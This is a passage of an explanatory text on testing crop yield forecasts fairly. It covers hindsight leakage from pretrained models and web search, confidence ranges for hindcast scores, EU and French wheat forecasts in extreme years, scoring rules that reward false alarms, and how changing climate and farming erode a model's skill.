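### Models that have already seen the test years

A pretrained model contains information from its training data that the forecaster did not supply. TabPFN's training data does not reveal the test year's yield, because its developers trained it only on artificial tables. The forecaster gives it real yields from other years during the test and can leave out the test year.

The software's release date can still matter. Sabo and colleagues' TabPFN forecast for South Africa is dated early April 2024, but they cite a 2025 paper as the source of TabPFN. If they ran the forecast only after the version in that paper came out, it was strictly a hindcast, even though it used no input data from after its stated date.

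Machine-learned weather models pose a more serious problem, because their training data may include the season being replayed. If a model was trained on weather from 1979 to 2018, its forecast for June 2010 comes from a network already fitted to the weather of June 2010. A yield hindcast that uses this forecast may include information about weather after the cut-off, even if the forecaster starts the weather model on the right date. Only seasons from 2019 onwards avoid this problem.

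Comparing errors before and after the end of training has little power to detect leakage. With 16 seasons inside the training period and seven after it, the difference between the two root mean square errors has a standard error of about 32%, if the seasons are independent and the errors are normally distributed. Leakage that cut the error by a fifth would be almost impossible to detect in one region.

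A language model's training data may include the outcome being forecast. Recent training text probably includes reports that French wheat failed in 2016, and instructing the model to ignore everything after May 2016 doesn't remove that information. Web search can also reveal the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* tests a language model on past questions, using pages from searches limited to dates before each outcome. Such pages can still contain later information, for instance because someone updated them without changing the date.

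*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports the model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. With leak-free pages, the score was 0.24, the same as without search and hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With pages that strongly or directly revealed later information, it fell by more than half, to 0.108. The questions were not about crops, but a model asked about a past harvest could find a harvest report in the same way.

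Anyone testing a language model's yield forecasts should use harvests from after its training ended and give it only documents saved before the forecast's cut-off date. A new model has only one or two such seasons, so most of the evidence will have to come from live forecasts.

### A dated log for one replay

A forecaster can prevent most of these leaks by listing, before running the model, the information that was available on the forecast date. The log below is for a replay of the South African maize forecast of 2 April 2024. It assumes Seguini and colleagues' release schedule for greenness data and a two-week delay for weather data.

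| Item | Use the version available on 2 April 2024 | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Greenness, October to December 2023 | Final values | Later reprocessing |
| Greenness, 1 January to 20 February | Fourth update | Final values, due from about 11 April to 21 May |
| Greenness, 21 to 29 February | Third update | Later versions |
| Greenness, 1 to 10 March | Second update | Later versions |
| Greenness, 11 to 20 March | First update | Later versions |
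| Greenness, 21 to 31 March | First estimate | Later versions |
| Reanalysis weather | Data up to about 19 March | The last 12 days of March |
| Crop map | Newest edition released by 2 April | A map of the 2023/24 season |
| Yields up to 2022 | Final figures as published by then | Later corrections |
| Yield of 2023 | Final figure if already out, otherwise the latest estimate | A final figure released after 2 April |
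| Yield of 2024 | None | All reported results until the forecast is on file |
| Model and settings | Software released by then, with settings chosen on earlier harvests | Choices based on the 2024 result |

The software version in the model row depends on the purpose of the replay. To estimate how a new model would have handled 2024, the forecaster can use later software, provided that its training data contain nothing from after the cut-off date and the log records its version. To reconstruct what an agency could have published on 2 April 2024, the forecaster must also use software that was available on that date.

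For archives that keep only final values, Alfalah suggests a stricter option of using a value only if it had stopped changing by the deadline. This removes the leak, but in the South African replay it would also discard all greenness data after December, including the March values that matter most. Simulated early versions are a better compromise, and the log should mark them as simulated.

For a replay of 2010, several rows would have no true archived version. The forecaster can recalculate greenness without later images and apply today's delay to the weather data, but that spring's provisional yield estimates may survive only in old bulletins. If nobody can find them, the forecaster can run the replay once with the final 2009 yield and once without it to see how much the forecast depends on that figure.

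## Whether past skill carries over to future seasons and bad years

A replay with no hindsight in it can still mislead. It covers few seasons, and the next one may be unlike any of them.

### How far a score can be off by chance

Suppose a forecaster replays 23 seasons and finds a national relative error of 8.8%. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the sum of their squares divided by the true error variance σ² follows a chi-square distribution with 23 degrees of freedom:

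23 × 8.8² / σ² ~ χ²(23)

In 95% of samples, such a variable lies between 11.69 and 38.08. Solving for σ at each end gives the range of true errors compatible with the score:

8.8 × √(23 / 38.08) = 6.8% and 8.8 × √(23 / 11.69) = 12.3%

The range reaches further up than down, so an unlucky user may face errors 40% larger than the hindcast suggested. It narrows slowly as seasons accumulate:

| Seasons replayed | 5 | 10 | 23 | 50 |
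|---|---|---|---|---|
| True errors compatible with a measured 8.8% | 5.5–21.6% | 6.1–15.4% | 6.8–12.3% | 7.4–10.9% |

Climate forecasters have the same difficulty. Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, conclude that twenty hindcasts are too few to assess the skill of a seasonal forecast.

More regions help little if they share their weather. Let the errors of any two provinces have a correlation ρ. Their squares then have a correlation ρ², and k provinces tell a forecaster as much about the typical provincial error as

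k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

independent ones would. With ρ at 0.7, eight provinces count as 1.8 and a hundred as 2.0. For the national error they add nothing, because there is still only one national harvest a year.

A short record may also not include the kind of season that matters most. A crop failure that occurs on average once in 50 years is missing from 63% of 23-year records, and no score computed from those records can reflect it.

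### EU wheat in the worst and best years

The European Commission's wheat forecasts provide rare evidence of forecasting skill in bad years, because the Joint Research Centre issued them before the harvest. *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts*, by Marijn van der Velde and colleagues at the centre, covers 25 member states from 1993 to 2013. For each country, the team picked the years with the lowest, median and highest reported yields and traced every forecast issued during those seasons, 440 in total.

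By July, forecasts for the median years were within about 2% of the reported yield. Forecasts for the lowest-yielding years were about 10% too high, and those for the highest-yielding years were about 8% too low. For the high-yielding years, forecasts were 12 to 30% too low in March and then rose steadily. Forecasts for the low-yielding years improved less as the season went on.

In five years, large weather systems damaged wheat in several countries at once. The table shows each loss relative to the previous five-year average, and the share of that loss the forecasts missed.

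| Year and countries | Weather | Loss (million tonnes) | Missed in June | Missed in the last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003: Germany, France | Drought and heat | 8.1 | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| 2006: Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Drought | 2.3 | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| 2007: Belgium, Netherlands, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | Heavy rain in the west, drought in the east | 4.1 | 48.0% | 37.4% |
| 2011: Denmark, Estonia, Sweden | Dry spring, wet summer | 0.1 | 12.8% | 6.6% |
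| 2012: Austria, Czech Republic, Ireland, UK | Heat in the first two, heavy rain in the others | 2.9 | 78.4% | 47.9% |

The forecasts predicted most of the loss in the two pure drought years but much less of it in 2007 and 2012, when rain did part of the damage. The 2011 loss was too small for its percentages to mean much. The table pools wet and dry countries, so it doesn't separate out how much of the 2007 and 2012 misses came from rain. Rain is a likely cause, though, because the statistical models took all their inputs from the centre's crop simulation, which represents water shortage well but leaves out most rain damage. In Spain, Italy and Hungary, the forecasts anticipated drought losses about two months ahead.

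Analysts sometimes set the figure by hand when they expected a yield that no statistical method would produce. For Luxembourg's record low of 5.54 t/ha in 2011, they entered 5.82, the lowest forecast they had ever made for the country. The centre has recorded its analysts' methods since 2006. Its forecasts came within 5% of the actual yield in nine of the 36 extreme harvests since then. Analysts had set three of those nine forecasts by hand and based the other six on past years with similar weather.

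National misses partly cancelled out. From 2009 to 2013, the forecast of total EU wheat production was never more than 2.3% off.

### Why a good forecast looks too mild in a bad year

Some of this pattern would appear even if the forecasts were as good as the data allowed. Write the yield anomaly as the sum of a part x that the forecaster can predict and an independent part e that nobody can:

y = x + e

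The best forecast is x. If x accounts for a share R² of the variance and both parts are normally distributed, then among all years that end with the anomaly y

average forecast = R² × y

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the same result for normally distributed simulated data. If half the variance in yield is predictable, a year that ends 20% below normal should, on average, have had a forecast of 10% below normal. The worst harvests tend to occur when both predictable and unpredictable factors reduce yields, and the forecast includes only the predictable ones.

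The forecast is unbiased for a user, who sees it before the yield is known. When the forecast is 10% below normal, yields average 10% below normal.

The formula explains much of the average error in the EU forecasts. The 25 countries had an average of 14 or 15 seasons each, and the lowest yield in that many seasons is typically about 1.7 standard deviations below normal. If the standard deviation is 10% of the normal yield, the worst year is 17% below normal. A forecast that explains half the variance would be 8.5% below normal, which is 10% above the reported yield. In the best year, the same forecast would be 7% too low. Van der Velde and colleagues found 10% and 8%. The 10% standard deviation is an assumption, so the close match is partly luck, but the average errors alone don't show that the centre handles extremes badly. The contrast between dry and wet years is better evidence of a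 weakness, because it suggests that the system can predict less of the variance when rain causes the damage.

Stretching the forecasts to correct their mildness would be a mistake. With R² at 0.5, doubling every forecast anomaly removes the average error in the worst years, but it also doubles the mean square error over all years, from half the variance to all of it. The forecast then has no more skill than predicting the average yield every year.

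Grouping the seasons by forecast instead of by outcome gives a fairer check. An agency can take every year in which it forecast a yield at least 10% below normal and compare the average forecast with the average actual yield.

### Scoring only the disasters

Judging forecasters by who predicted a crop failure rewards the wrong one, and Lerch and colleagues show why. They simulated 10,000 cases in which a perfect forecaster can predict a third of the variance, and compared three forecasts, first on all cases and then on the most extreme 5%. Their extremes were high values, but because the distribution is symmetric, the table presents them as low yields. The last row is a further calculation for the same distribution. Errors are mean square errors in units of the yield variance.

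| Forecast | All years | Worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Average yield every year | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible minus 2.5 standard deviations | 6.96 | 1.61 |
| Two standard deviations below normal every year | 5.00 | 0.14 |

If forecasts are scored only in disaster years, a forecaster who predicts a disaster every spring will have the lowest error, because false alarms in normal years aren't counted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries run out.

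Weighting bad years more heavily in the score rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of a bad year. If each year's penalty is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster whose true belief is the probability density g(y) gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). If disasters get a weight of one and all other outcomes get zero, the forecaster does best by treating a disaster as certain.

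Lerch and colleagues say there is no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts. For probability forecasts there is one, which is to put the weight on the yield levels and keep every year in the test. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the yield will be z or less, and r a threshold such as 3 t/ha. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over all z up to r

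where 1{y ≤ z} is one if the yield turned out to be z or less, and zero otherwise. A forecaster who gives too high a probability of a yield below 3 t/ha pays for it in each good year. In the simulation, the best possible forecast scored 0.018 on this measure, the unchanging average forecast 0.019 and the exaggerated one 0.575, where lower is better. The censored likelihood score, which uses logarithms, ranks them in the same order.

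A Brier score for a single threshold works the same way and is easier to explain. If a disaster occurs one year in ten, a constant 100% warning scores 0.90 over all years, and a constant 10% warning scores 0.09. On the disaster years alone, the constant 100% warning scores 0, the best possible score.

These scores reward honest forecasts, but they can't make up for a record with too few disasters. Twenty-three seasons would be too few to detect the difference between 0.018 and 0.019. In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on an ordinary logarithmic score generally detected the better forecast at least as often as tests weighted towards the extremes. An agency with a short record should therefore start with an unweighted score over all its seasons.

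The dilemma also becomes less severe as forecasts improve. When a forecaster can predict most of the variance, the best forecast scores best even on the extreme cases. Scoring only disasters is therefore most misleading for forecasts issued early in the season.

### French wheat in 2016

Just before the 2016 wheat harvest, forecasts put the French yield at 7.23 t/ha, close to the average of the previous five years. The actual yield was 5.4 t/ha, the lowest since 1986 according to Ben-Ari (2020), in *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment*, so the forecasts were about a third too high. The first sign of the low yields came from farmers, who tweeted their results as they harvested.

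In *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (2018), Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues studied the 27 northern departments that grow about two thirds of French wheat. In 2016, yields there averaged 27.7% below trend. In every earlier year since 1959, the shortfall had been 16% or less. A random forest trained on those regional averages could not have forecast so large a loss from any weather data, because its predictions are averages of past outcomes.

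The weather was also unlike that of earlier seasons. December 2015 was warmer than any other December since 1958, May 2016 was the wettest May in the record, and June had the least sunshine. Experts knew about the flooding and the leaf diseases but still expected an average harvest. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest this was because the crop had looked strong at the end of winter and the experts trusted fungicides to protect it.

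To test whether weather data could have given a warning, the team fitted logistic regressions to the harvests of 1959 to 2015 and applied them to 2016. The inputs included cool December days, spring rainfall and June night temperatures. In these models, a wet spring raises the probability of a large loss more after a warm December. If the number of December days with a maximum between 0 and 10 °C falls from 20 to 10, the probability of a loss above 10% rises from 0.12 to 0.20 when spring rainfall is average, and from 0.20 to 0.51 when the spring is wet.

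For 2016, the average probability across the departments was 0.46 for a loss above 10% and 0.71 for a loss above 15%. In the earlier years, such losses had occurred with frequencies of 0.14 and 0.08. These are strong warnings, but they overstate what a forecaster could have done:

- The two probabilities contradict each other. Every loss above 15% is also a loss above 10%, so the second figure can't be the larger one. The team fitted the two models separately, and the contradiction shows how loosely the data pin them down.
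- The team chose the inputs using data that included 2016, as it acknowledges. Only the coefficients came from the other years.
- "Spring" rainfall ran from April to July, and the harvest was under way by mid-July.

Past years with similar weather would have been an unclear guide to the 2016 harvest. The closest match to 2016 in autumn temperature and spring rainfall was 2007, which had a poor harvest. The next closest was 2012, when France's yield was the median for 1993 to 2013.

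Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023), in *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, later had better evidence from field trials at eight research stations, which cover the harvests of 2014 to 2019. The plants had formed up to 40% fewer grains than expected, and the grains were up to 30% lighter. The team divided the yield loss among these causes:

| Cause | Stage | Share of the loss |
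|---|---|---|
| Too little light | Flowering | 31% |
| Waterlogged soil without oxygen | Grain filling | 26% |
| Heavy rain damaging the flowers | Flowering | 19% |
| Leaf diseases | Grain filling | 11% |
| Ear blight | Grain filling | 10% |
| Unexplained | | 3% |

The shares are less certain than they look because the regressions behind them cover only eight sites and can't cleanly separate the effects of low light from those of heavy rain, since dark days were also rainy.

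The timing of the damage is better established, and it helps explain why the forecasts failed. At flowering, around the start of June, the crop's biomass was within about 10% of normal at the stations that measured it, so a satellite or a growth simulation would have shown a healthy crop. Dense wheat is also hard to judge from space because, as *Challenges and opportunities in remote sensing-based crop monitoring* notes, greenness indices stop rising once the canopy is thick. A forecaster in early May could not have known about most of the damage because it had not happened yet. By early July, the rain and the weeks of low sunlight were on record, but the forecasting systems had no way to estimate the yield loss from them.

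Simulated weather can supply some of the seasons that a record lacks. *Simulating compound weather extremes responsible for critical crop failure* (Pfleiderer, Jézéquel and colleagues, 2021) uses random weather generators to produce weather sequences like that of 2016. These simulations can show how likely such weather is, but a yield model must still represent how that weather affects the crop.

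### What changes between the record and the next season

The French wheat failure of 2016 was outside the record when it happened. The record now includes it, along with other bad years. *Wheat production* (2026), from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, lists 2003, 2007, 2016 and 2024 as the worst wheat years since 1980, each more than 10% below trend. The 2007, 2016 and 2024 seasons all had a mild winter, a wet spring and too little sunshine.

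The changing climate explains part of this. Ben-Ari and colleagues estimate from climate models that a December with as few cool days as in 2015 had about a 2% chance of occurring in the 1950s and about a 6% chance in the 2010s. A forecaster who counts such winters over the whole record will therefore underestimate the present risk. Projections for later in the century differ in detail. INRAE expects mild winters with very wet springs to become up to 12 times more frequent in northern France if greenhouse gas emissions are high. *Past and future wheat yield losses in France's breadbasket* (Nóia-Júnior, Martre and colleagues, 2025) projects that losses from heat will double and losses from flooding will fall by about a third. The change that has already happened matters more for next year's forecast than either projection.

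When yields become more variable, a model's error grows even if its skill stays the same. If the standard deviation of yields rises from 8 to 12% and the model still explains half the variance (a skill of 0.5), its error rises from 5.7 to 8.5%. Van der Velde and colleagues report that French and German wheat yields have become more variable since 2000.

New varieties and farming methods can reduce a model's skill. Suppose a model explains half the variance in yields through rainfall, and farmers then switch to a variety that responds half as strongly to rainfall. The old model now exaggerates the effect of every dry and wet year by a factor of two, and its skill falls from 0.5 to zero. Refitting the model would raise its skill only to 0.2, because rainfall now explains less of the variance, and the forecaster needs several harvests of the new variety to do this.

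Pests and their treatment change too. French farmers used more chemicals than usual in 2016, and disease still spread widely. A model trained on data from decades when fungicides worked would have associated wet springs with little damage. Earlier flowering would also change which weather causes the most loss. According to Nóia-Júnior and colleagues, if wheat flowered in early May instead of late May or early June, heavy rain and low light would become the main causes.

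Measurements change as well as crops. Suppose a model adds 1 t/ha for every 0.1 of greenness. If a new satellite reads 0.02 too high, every forecast is 0.2 t/ha too high until somebody recalibrates the data. If a statistical office starts dividing production by sown area instead of harvested area, and farmers abandon 10% of their fields, the official yield drops by 10% although nothing has changed on the farms. The Joint Research Centre's weather data came from 700 stations in its first season and from more than 4,000 by 2018. The centre recalculates its past indicators whenever it changes the system, which keeps the inputs consistent, but errors from the 1990s then come from a system with much poorer data.

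### Holding out the hardest years

A forecaster can test for some of these dangers by keeping all of the most unusual seasons out of the training data. Leaving out one year at a time only partly does this, because when 2003 is the test year, a model can still learn about drought from 1976.

Picking the held-out years by their weather is better than picking them by their yields. The lowest-yielding years include those in which unforeseeable things went wrong, so even the best forecast will look too optimistic across them. Picking the years that were driest or hottest up to the cut-off date avoids this bias, because the forecaster already knew about the drought or heat.

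Nóia Júnior and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They calibrated a wheat growth simulation on trials from 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2019, leaving out 2016 and 2018 because disease was widespread in both years. The yield error was 6% in the calibration years, but the simulation overestimated biomass and yield in both excluded years. This did not surprise the team, because the simulation does not model disease or waterlogging. However, anyone who had seen only the 6% error would have trusted the simulation too much.

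Results are more encouraging in drought-prone countries. In the Algerian hindcasts, May forecasts of national barley yield had about the same error in the lowest-yielding quarter of years as over all years. The rainfall and greenness data probably captured the cause of those poor harvests.

Some tests leave out locations rather than years. The model that Nóia-Júnior and colleagues used for their projections explains about 59% of past yield variability in the French wheat belt. They tested it by leaving out each of eight locations in turn, so it had always learned from the other seven in the same season. The 59% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict yields in a new year.

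Holding out the latest years tests for all the gradual changes at once. In the Pakistani data, this removed the random forest's advantage over a trend line. For French wheat, a forecaster could run a sharper test by training one model on all harvests up to 2023 and another on the same harvests without 2007 and 2016, then using both to predict 2024 from the data available in June. If only the first model predicted a poor harvest, it would show that forecasting systems can learn from similar past failures, though a single season would not show how often they do.

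### Live and hindcast skill in climate forecasting

Climate forecasters have studied the gap between hindcast and live skill more closely. In *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) identified one cause in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

Every climate model drifts towards its own long-run average temperature as a forecast runs on, so forecasters subtract its average error. In a hindcast, they often calculate that average over the same years they are testing, whereas a live forecaster has only past years. Risbey and colleagues took hindcasts from 1999 onwards and corrected them once with averages from the test years and once with averages from 1982 to 1998.

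Six months ahead, forecasts corrected with hindsight were more accurate than those corrected without it for almost all the models, and for some models they were more accurate in 80% of the comparisons. The models' average errors had changed between the two periods. One model's forecasts were about 1 °C too warm when corrected without hindsight, although an anomaly of 0.5 °C is enough to define an El Niño. Two of the models that ranked among the best with hindsight were among the worst without it.

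Leaving out the test year did not help. Even when the team removed up to seven years around each forecast, the correction hardly changed, because the remaining years still came from the same period.

This comparison is between one kind of hindcast and a stricter kind, so it measures only one source of false skill, not the whole gap between hindcasts and live forecasts. Risbey and colleagues point out that live skill can be higher than hindcast skill if the later years happen to be easier to predict. Partly for such reasons, experts disagree about how good El Niño forecasts are. According to the review by Risbey and colleagues, Barnston and colleagues concluded that climate models now outperform statistical ones, while DelSole and Tippett found climate models no better than a simple regression.

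The finding applies directly to yield hindcasts that use seasonal climate forecasts, if the forecaster corrected the climate model with averages that include later years. It also applies to leave-one-year-out tests where yields have a trend. It matters less for a regression fitted to observed rainfall in a country with stable yields, because that model has no drift to correct.

The size of the effect does not carry over. For a yield forecast, a shift in the average error adds its square to the mean square error. If the hindcast error is 8% and yields move 4% away from the level the model expects, the live error becomes

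√(8² + 4²) = 8.9%

A shift of 8% would raise the forecast error from 8% to 11.3%. After 23 seasons, a measured error of 8% is compatible with a true error of up to 11.2%. That shift would fall barely outside this range and a smaller one could fall within it, so a forecaster would have trouble detecting either from the size of the errors. A forecaster could detect the larger shift sooner from the direction of the errors, because about five forecasts in six would miss in the same direction.
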